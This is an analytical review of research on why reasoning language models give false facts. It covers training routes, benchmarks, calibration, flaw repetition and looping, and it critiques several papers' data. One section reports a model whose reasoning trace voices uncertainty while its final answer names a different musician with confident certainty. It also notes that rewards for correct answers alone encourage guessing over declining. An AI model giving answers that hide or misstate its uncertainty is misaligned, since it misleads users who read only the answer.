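# Flaw repetition and think–answer mismatch: how reasoning models get facts wrong

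## How reasoning models are trained and how their factual errors are counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving a final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 made such models well known in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone can download. Reasoning models do much better than their predecessors at competition mathematics and programming, but early reports seemed to disagree about whether they also get more facts right.

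Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, an ordinary chat model replies at once with a name. A reasoning model might first write a few hundred words about what the award honours and who works in that field, propose a candidate, question it, return to it, and then write "Michio Sugeno". Everything before that name is the trace, and the name is the final answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces a reasoning text $T$ and an answer $A$. The model uses $T$ as input when it writes $A$, but the two need not agree.

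Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from a few experimental designs, reasoning models have much the same internal structure as chat models. They differ from chat models because they get extra training.

### Three training routes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sort reasoning models by how developers trained them from the backbone model, which is usually the model they started from. Some developers use only reinforcement learning (RL-only). Others first train the model to imitate worked reasoning, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then apply reinforcement learning (SFT+RL). A third group uses only SFT (SFT-only). DeepSeek has built models in all three ways and described them in a single paper, so they make convenient examples.

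R1-Zero is DeepSeek's RL-only model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books, and gave it a template with one slot for reasoning and another for the answer. The model then makes a group of attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and pays 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, plus a separate reward for keeping to the format. Leaving the format reward aside, each attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ gets a score relative to the others, its advantage:

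$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. The +1.7 applies to the whole text of a successful attempt, including any false statement in the trace that didn't make the answer wrong.

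R1-Zero learned to reason without being shown how. During training, its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens (word fragments) to thousands, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

This procedure needs problems whose answers a program can check, so the training tasks are mostly mathematics and code. A program can match a number against an answer key or run code against hidden tests. It cannot check an essay or even a mathematical proof this way, so DeepSeek left proofs out. For R1-Zero, the company also avoided training a second neural network to judge free text, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge over a long training run. The reasoning problems for reinforcement learning consisted of about 26,000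 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The science questions come closest to factual recall. Each has four to eight options, and only the right one is rewarded, so a blind guess among four gets an average reward of 0.25 and an admission of ignorance gets 0.

DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT+RL. It collected thousands of long worked solutions and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. Many were correct attempts by R1-Zero that annotators and another model had rewritten for readability. Such fine-tuning raises the probability of each next word in the text, whether or not the text is true. DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning of the kind described above.

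R1's training was more complex than the label suggests. DeepSeek used the partly trained model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added examples of writing, translation and factual question answering. It then started again from V3-Base, training it on all 800,000 examples. In a final round of reinforcement learning, reward models also scored helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 was therefore trained on factual questions, unlike R1-Zero, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the imitation stage.

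DeepSeek made its SFT-only models by fine-tuning smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Training a model to copy a stronger model's output is called distillation. The small model learns to write text that resembles R1's, and no step in its training checks whether its own answers are true.

### Two question sets and three grades

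Researchers measure factual errors by asking a model short questions without giving it a search engine. The most widely cited set of such questions is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The collection was adversarial, so the writer kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The remaining questions are obscure, such as one that asks for the exact day a Carrie Underwood album was certified Gold. About a third of all the answers are dates.

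Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for instance because reputable websites give different answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, citing wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and repetitive questions.

TriviaQA is older and easier than SimpleQA. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it to test reading, pairing 95,956 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites with web pages and Wikipedia articles. A typical question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Yao and colleagues leave out the source text and ask only the question, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In their runs, DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, got 76.8% of TriviaQA right and 23.8% of SimpleQA.

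The evaluation uses TriviaQA's validation questions, with a reported total of 17,944. This total is the sum of 7,993 questions with Wikipedia articles and 9,951 with web pages. Since Joshi and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the collection for validation, many questions must be counted twice. The set therefore has considerably fewer distinct questions than reported, though this probably has little effect on a comparison between two models.

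SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because a reply that contradicts the right answer is marked incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the match up. A language model grades the replies. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the graded replies themselves and disagreed with the model's grade on two.

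Because declining is a grade of its own, a model can become more accurate and more often wrong at the same time. Put 100 questions to two models. Model A gets 30 right and 30 wrong and declines 40. Model B gets 35 right and 65 wrong and declines none. B is more accurate, and it also gives more than twice as many false answers. If a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, B hallucinates far more, yet a ranking by accuracy puts it first. Real models differ in this way too, as some of the SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues show:

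| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B (invented) | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |

Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-p$ for an incorrect one. Model A then earns $30 - 30p$ and model B earns $35 - 65p$, so they score the same at $p = 1/7$. B scores higher only if a false answer does less than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the break-even penalty is higher, about 0.38, so Claude is still preferable if a false answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good.

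### The puzzle of early 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA correctly, against 24.9% for its predecessor, V3. SimpleQA has enough questions that the standard error of this difference is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Three months later, OpenAI's results seemed to point the other way. The system card for its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) gave a hallucination rate on SimpleQA of 51% for o3 and 44% for the older o1. On PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people, the rate doubled from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3. The programmer Simon Willison remarked at the time that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, which limited how far outsiders could examine that result. These figures are dated, and OpenAI marks o3 as no longer in production, but their apparent conflict with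 DeepSeek's result prompted Yao and colleagues to run their study.

The conflict is less direct than it sounds because o3 was also more accurate than o1, by 49% to 47% on SimpleQA and by 59% to 47% on PersonQA. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, which is the step from model A to model B. OpenAI does not specify in the card whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. Either way, o1 declined far more PersonQA questions than o3. The figures are 37% and 8% if the rate is a share of all questions, and about 44% and 12% if it is a share of attempts.

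DeepSeek published only the percentage of correct answers, which does not show whether R1 gave more or fewer false answers than V3. The comparisons also have different baselines. V3 is a chat model, whereas o1 is already a reasoning model, so the rise from o1 to o3 does not show how reasoning training affects a model that has had none.

OpenAI's earlier results are more relevant to that question, and they suggest that reasoning helps. In the table above, o1-preview has more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than GPT-4o, although it was not necessarily built from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) tentatively suggests that a model that spends longer thinking may be able to recognise when it does not know the answer. If so, o3 had lost some of that ability half a year later, or was less likely to act on it.

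DeepSeek's own numbers are not uniformly good news for R1 either. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA it scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%. A later version of the paper by Guo and colleagues also gives the English SimpleQA score at each stage of R1's development:

| Model or stage | Correct on SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|
| V3, the chat model | 24.9 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 30.3 |
| R1 after the first imitation stage | 17.8 |
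| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 28.2 |
| R1 after restarting from V3-Base on the larger collection | 24.9 |
| R1, finished | 30.1 |

R1-Zero, which had no imitation stage, scored as well as the finished R1, and each round of reinforcement learning raised the score of the model that had just been through imitation. These results count against the view that reinforcement learning harms factual accuracy unless imitation comes first. But again, the scores are percentages of correct answers, so the number of false answers is unknown.

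There are now three main views on how reasoning training affects factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the training route. In their view, imitation followed by reinforcement learning makes a model more factual, while either one alone makes it less factual. Another view attributes errors to the reward, since rewarding only correct final answers encourages a model to guess and gives it no incentive to decline. The third view is that thinking helps recall, because a model that writes down related facts can reach an answer it would have missed if it had replied immediately.

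## The case that incomplete training causes the errors, and the case against it

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and found that the results differed by training route. All four SFT+RL models scored higher than their counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The other eight each averaged lower than their counterparts across the two sets, although four of them scored slightly higher on one.

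| Route | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA (% correct) | TriviaQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+RL | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT+RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL-only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
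| RL-only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL-only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT-only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT-only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT-only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT-only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
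| SFT-only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

If the training route made no difference, there would be a 1 in 495 chance that the four models with a higher average were exactly the four SFT+RL models. Some of the losses are also large. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its correct answers on TriviaQA, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost an average of 9.6 points across the two sets.

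Yao and colleagues plausibly suggest that imitation alone teaches a model the format of long reasoning but not how to use it to search its memory and try again. Reinforcement learning alone is unstable, and they suspect that it leaves some models looping or giving answers that don't follow from their reasoning. A model that goes through both stages first learns the format, then gets feedback on the answers its reasoning leads to.

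*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Yao co-wrote, describes findings that support the same conclusion. In those findings, imitation weakens a model on tasks unlike its training examples, and later reinforcement learning repairs part of the damage. R1's SimpleQA score recovered after its first imitation stage, which looks like the same effect.

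### Other differences between the pairs

DeepSeek's figures don't fit well with the claim about reinforcement learning alone, though. R1-Zero matched the finished R1 on SimpleQA and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, scored 66.4% to R1's 63.7% on the Chinese counterpart. These two models share a developer and a base model, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing, say, DeepMath-Zero and GLM-4-Z1-32B. But R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, while the RL-only models in the table have 7 to 32 billion, so perhaps reinforcement learning without imitation harms only smaller models. Yao and colleagues did not evaluate R1-Zero.

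The researchers wanted to compare each reasoning model with the model its training started from, but they could not always do so. They compared R1 with the chat model V3 because V3-Base was too expensive to run. They also used a chat model as the baseline for GLM-4-Z1-9B, and they compared Qwen3-32B with itself with thinking switched off. The Qwen3-32B comparison measures the effect of writing a trace, since the weights are identical. So three of the four SFT+RL baselines had chat training, whereas nearly all the baselines for the other training routes are base models, which have only learned to continue text.

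With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gets 6.7% on SimpleQA, which counts as a gain of 0.9 points. But Qwen3-14B-Base, which is less than half the size, gets 7.8%. Larger models in a family usually know more, so Qwen3-32B might well have shown a loss if it had been compared with its own base model.

The label "SFT-only" also fits Qwen3-14B poorly. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training for the smaller Qwen3 models. The first is ordinary distillation on texts from larger Qwen3 models. In the second, the small model writes its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards the larger model's. The small model therefore learns from its own attempts, which it cannot do by imitating fixed texts, although this isn't outcome-reward reinforcement learning because nothing rewards a correct final answer. Without Qwen3-14B, the SFT-only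 group consists of four DeepSeek models fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples, which is weak evidence about SFT-only training in general.

Training of the SFT+RL models also continued past the first two stages. Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned again, on answers with and without reasoning, and then trained with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some of the rewards aimed to reduce hallucination when the model answers from retrieved documents. The developers also have an in-house test of whether the model notices false premises in questions instead of making up an answer. In thinking mode, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its score on this test as 50.4 after the first two stages, 61.3 after the extra fine-tuning and 68.1 at the end. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, changed little (91.4 to 90.9). The later stages seem to have changed how the model handles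 dubious questions more than what it knows.

The prompts may also have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues gave base models three example questions with answers, and for fairness they included the same examples in the prompts for models that use a chat format. DeepSeek warns that such examples consistently make R1 perform worse, and models distilled from R1 may share this weakness. The effect on R1 itself was probably small. It scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, 1.6 points below DeepSeek's own figure, but V3 also scored 1.1 points below the figure DeepSeek reported for it.

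### Small gains and missing answers

GLM-4-Z1-32B's gain on SimpleQA is 0.6 points, from 8.4% to 9.0%. With 4,326 questions, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.084 \times 0.916 + 0.090 \times 0.910}{4326}} \approx 0.0061,$$

or 0.61 points. Chance easily produces a gain of one standard error. (The formula treats the two runs as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.) DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model, also gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, and there Yao and colleagues play the gain down as "merely 0.6%". The TriviaQA gains are more solid. GLM-4-Z1-32B's 2.7 points would be about four standard errors even if only half of the reported 17,944 questions were distinct.

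A bigger difficulty is that Yao and colleagues graded declined answers separately but, like DeepSeek, published only the percentage of correct answers. It is therefore unclear whether MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell to 15.5% on TriviaQA because it gave many more false answers or because many of its traces hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### Confidence and hidden states

Yao and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They hypothesize that the incomplete training routes damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure confidence, they asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times and calculated the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If seven of the ten replies are "Brunei", the confidence is 0.7.

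They summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). In its usual form, this sorts $n$ questions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with confidence 1.0 and gets 48 right, and answers another 40 with confidence 0.5 and gets 16 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, so the calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.16$. Perfect calibration would give 0.

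Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, the one SFT+RL model in this test. It rose by 0.042 (to 0.156) for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.015 (to 0.127) for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and by 0.073 (to 0.183) for Qwen3-14B. The directions of these changes fit the hypothesis, but GLM-4-Z1-32B started with a higher error than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ended up only slightly better calibrated.

Calibration doesn't track accuracy here either. Qwen3-14B had the largest rise in calibration error but gained 1.7 points on TriviaQA, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost 5.7 points with hardly any change in calibration. These results are poor support for Yao and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use calibration error as a warning sign of hallucination. Sampling settings may also have contributed, since they differed between some reasoning models and their baselines, and more randomness makes ten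 replies agree less often.

The next experiment asks whether a miscalibrated model still holds usable information about its own uncertainty. Yao and colleagues recorded each model's internal activations at the last token of a question, before it had written anything. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the model would answer correctly, and tested it on a fifth of the TriviaQA questions that they had held back. They report that the probe did better on SFT+RL models than on their baselines and much worse on the others:

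| Model | Probe accuracy, baseline → reasoning model (%) | TriviaQA accuracy, baseline → reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' TriviaQA accuracies to the decimal. They also make little sense as probe results. Reversing the predictions of a two-option classifier that is right 15.5% of the time would make it right 84.5% of the time, so the classifier would contain a great deal of information about whether the model will be correct.

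The most likely explanation for the nine exact matches is that someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. A broken probe that always predicted "correct" would score about the same as the model, but on a random fifth of the questions its score would typically differ from the full-set figure by more than half a point, so it would be extremely unlikely to match exactly nine times. The real results may still support the claim, but the printed ones are not evidence that any model lost information about its uncertainty. Hu and colleagues repeat the broader claim that hallucination arises from a mismatch between uncertainty and accuracy, and mention no correction.

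Yao and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the size of the weight changes during training explains hallucination. They measured the average absolute change per parameter in four models, which ranged from about 0.00004 in DeepMath-Zero to about 0.0115 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. In their discussion, they conclude that the size of the change cannot fully explain hallucination, since the model that changed most hallucinated relatively little. But in their conclusion, they write that the smaller changes under SFT-only and RL-only training "may explain their hallucination". Their comparison cannot settle this, because the four models come from different families and only one had SFT+RL training. Still, DeepMath-Zero lost more than a third of its correct TriviaQA answers after a tiny change to its weights, which suggests that training changed how it answers more than it erased what it knew.

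### The case against the reward

Li and Ng (2025) attribute the errors to the reward for correct final answers. Their NeurIPS paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (earlier titled *The Hallucination Dilemma*), compares six reasoning models with chat models: R1 with V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four models distilled from R1 with chat models of the same size.

They used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval that they used, the model sees a question with two candidate answers and has to pick the correct one. All six reasoning models did worse than their counterparts. This selection from the results gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers:

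| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base after Li and Ng's training | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

R1 does worse than V3 on all three tests, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues found. Both results can be true, because recalling an obscure date is a different task from resisting a popular falsehood. Hu and colleagues consider the effect of full SFT+RL training unresolved, with these two studies on opposite sides.

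The comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models are distilled and had no reinforcement learning, so their results show at most that training by imitation does harm, which both studies accept. R1 was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. o1 beats GPT-4o on all three tests, although Li and Ng do not count the two models as a pair.

On HaluEval, guessing between two answers should give about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets 11.6% and even the ordinary chat model gets 38.4%. A model would need to know many of the right answers to avoid them so consistently. More likely, many replies were incomplete or in the wrong format and were counted as errors.

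Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval cases in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong. Most of the errors came from faulty steps in the trace, and the next most common kind was a wrong answer after correct reasoning. These cases give some evidence of how R1 fails, but they can't show how much more often it fails than V3 because they were selected for that outcome.

They support their case with three theorems about training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The first concerns the noise in training. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is correct, and let $v$ be the change a correct attempt makes to the model's weights. A simple form of reinforcement learning makes the update $v$ with probability $p$ and no update otherwise. The mean update is $pv$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2$.

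Li and Ng state that this variance is "extremely high" when $p$ is small, but $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. What grows is the variance relative to the squared mean:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2}{p^2\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. The proof does show that the signal gets noisier in relative terms as $p$ falls, and this is a real difficulty. With DeepSeek's groups of 16 attempts and $p = 0.01$, about 85% of groups contain no success, so the model learns nothing about correctness from them. But a noisy signal makes learning slow and erratic, which doesn't imply that the model will state more falsehoods.

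The second theorem is that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare correct answers, and Li and Ng argue that this variety increases the risk of hallucination. However, the proof assumes that the model keeps exploring, and Hu and colleagues report that basic reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied. According to the third theorem, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no training signal to change. That is correct and explains why a confident error survives training, but it doesn't explain where the error came from.

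Their remedy is more persuasive than the theorems. Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) checks each sentence of the trace against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence $z_j$ scores $f_j = 1$ if the passages support it, $-1$ if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "wait". For a trace of $N$ sentences the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j.$$

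FSPO also adjusts the advantage for individual sentences. In a successful attempt, it reverses the sign of the advantage for a contradicted sentence, so training makes that sentence less likely even though the final answer was right. It does the same for a supported sentence in a failed attempt, which makes that sentence more likely.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base this way on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its scores rose on all three hallucination tests, as the last two rows of the table show, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning to reply in the right format, since the untrained model scored close to chance. But Li and Ng also trained the same model on the same data with a reward for the final answer alone, and FSPO did better on both HaluEval and MATH-500. Those two runs differ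 only in the reward and how it is distributed over the text, so this comparison is much better evidence than the six pairs of released models that rewards affect factual errors.

The FSPO result is also evidence against the pipeline view. FSPO had no imitation stage, and it started from the same base model as DeepMath-Zero, which lost 20 points on TriviaQA. Li and Ng did not test their model on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, so it may not recall more facts than before. But reinforcement learning without prior imitation evidently does not always make a model less truthful.

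## Flaw repetition and think–answer mismatch

Yao and colleagues also describe two faults in the traces that could explain the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, a trace keeps returning to the same flawed idea, in the same or different words. The model may have the right fact in its weights, but it runs out of space before it tries anything else. In think–answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the trace reached.

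### Two examples

The example of flaw repetition comes from DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model. The model was asked what Daemon Targaryen tells Rhaenyra about living in fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*. In its trace, it generates a line that begins "Life is a game of fear", then repeatedly attributes it to Daemon with small changes of wording. It never generates a different line or gives an answer.

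This is an odd example of hallucination, because a reply without an answer contains no false statement. Under SimpleQA's rules, such a reply should count as "not attempted". If many cases of flaw repetition end this way, they lower a model's accuracy without increasing the number of false answers it gives.

In the example of mismatch, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an SFT-only model, is asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning trace, it settles on Freddie Keppard but adds that it is "not entirely confident". In its final answer, it names Fred Hager instead, with no sign of doubt, and describes the band as a studio group associated with OKeh Records.

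Yao and colleagues wrongly list "Freddie Keppard" as the correct answer, which makes it look as if the model reached the right answer in its trace and then gave a different one. The Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band. UCSB Library's *Jelly Roll Morton*, an online discography, lists him as leader when they recorded "Black Bottom Stomp" for Victor in September 1926. The trace and the answer were therefore both wrong, so the model did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But anyone who read only the answer would have missed the uncertainty in the trace.

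### How many errors the two behaviours explain

To find out how common the behaviours are, Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from one model per training route and had another model, Qwen3-32B, label them. These are the percentages of wrong answers that showed each behaviour:

| Model and route | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
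| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT+RL) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL-only) | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B or 32B (SFT-only) | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

It is unclear which SFT-only model was tested, because the paper's table names the 7B version and its text names the 32B version. This matters because smaller models tend to loop more. Size, rather than training route, may also explain some of the difference between DeepMath-Zero, which has 7 billion parameters, and GLM-4-Z1-32B, which has 32 billion. Sampling settings also affect looping, and Yao and colleagues don't list them for DeepMath-Zero. They also don't report checking the judge's labels against human readers.

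If the labels are accurate, more than three quarters of the wrong answers in every row show neither behaviour. DeepMath-Zero answers 65.6% of TriviaQA questions incorrectly. If none of these answers shows both behaviours, 19.0% of them show one, which is 12.5% of all the questions. The model scores 20.1 points below its backbone, so the two behaviours can explain at most 12.5 points of the loss, and at least 7.6 points must have another cause. They would explain the full 12.5 points only if the model would otherwise have answered every affected question correctly. If it had got 54.5% of them right, which is its backbone's average, they would explain about 6.8 points, or a third of the loss. Mismatch alone can explain at most 2.8 points.

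DeepMath-Zero has the highest rate of flaw repetition on SimpleQA, yet it scores slightly higher than its backbone, at 5.9% against 5.3%. It probably loops mostly on questions it would have got wrong anyway, which would make the loop more a symptom of missing knowledge than a cause of error. Errors with flaw repetition make up 16.7% of its SimpleQA replies but 9.6% of its replies on the easier TriviaQA. For GLM-4-Z1-32B the figures are 5.1% and 1.7%. To show that repetition makes errors more likely, Yao and colleagues would also have to report how often it occurs in correct replies.

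They state that two backbone models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, never show either behaviour. This finding has limited value because a model that answers directly writes little text in which it could loop and no reasoning trace that its answer could contradict.

### Why models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied loops on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. How often models loop depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token.

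Under greedy decoding, the small distilled model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Among the Qwen models distilled from R1, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. They prove a simple result about how such errors could lead to loops. Suppose that at some point in a trace the teacher takes the step that makes progress with probability $1-p$, and repeats something it has already written with probability $p$. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell which of $n$ candidates fits the problem at hand. Repeating is easy to learn because it is the same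 action every time. The student imitates the teacher best by matching the average frequencies:

$$P(\text{repeat}) = p, \qquad P(\text{right step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7, but the student assigns that step a probability of only 0.14, less than the 0.3 for repeating. Under greedy decoding, the teacher moves on and the student repeats itself. The student is then in much the same position as before, so it repeats itself again. Three candidates are enough for this to happen, since $0.7/3$ is about 0.23, which is still below 0.3.

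The same argument plausibly applies to factual questions, although Pipis and colleagues did not test any. For these questions, recalling a new candidate answer is harder than restating the one already in the trace, as DeepMath-Zero did with its invented line. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because a model becomes more confident in continuing a passage the more often it has repeated it.

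Raising the temperature gives the student a chance to escape a loop. But if every wrong choice leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average to choose the right step ($1/0.14$), while the teacher needs 1.4. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in real models. At higher temperatures most loops disappeared, but the students' responses remained much longer than the teacher's. They call temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct the errors in learning. It also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

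In some loops, a model repeats a mistake rather than a sentence. On one AIME problem, about sorting letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B started well, then kept re-deriving how a word is formed and finally repeated a single statement endlessly. When QwQ-32B took over the trace just before that final loop, it made substantial progress. On another problem, which asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22, the smaller model repeatedly made the same mistake with divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned probabilities favour the same choice whenever a similar decision comes up.

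Yao and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of loop, but a program that searches for repeated text would find only the first. Mistakes can also persist without any visible restart. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning after very little imitation training. In the model's incorrect traces, early errors typically carried through to the end.

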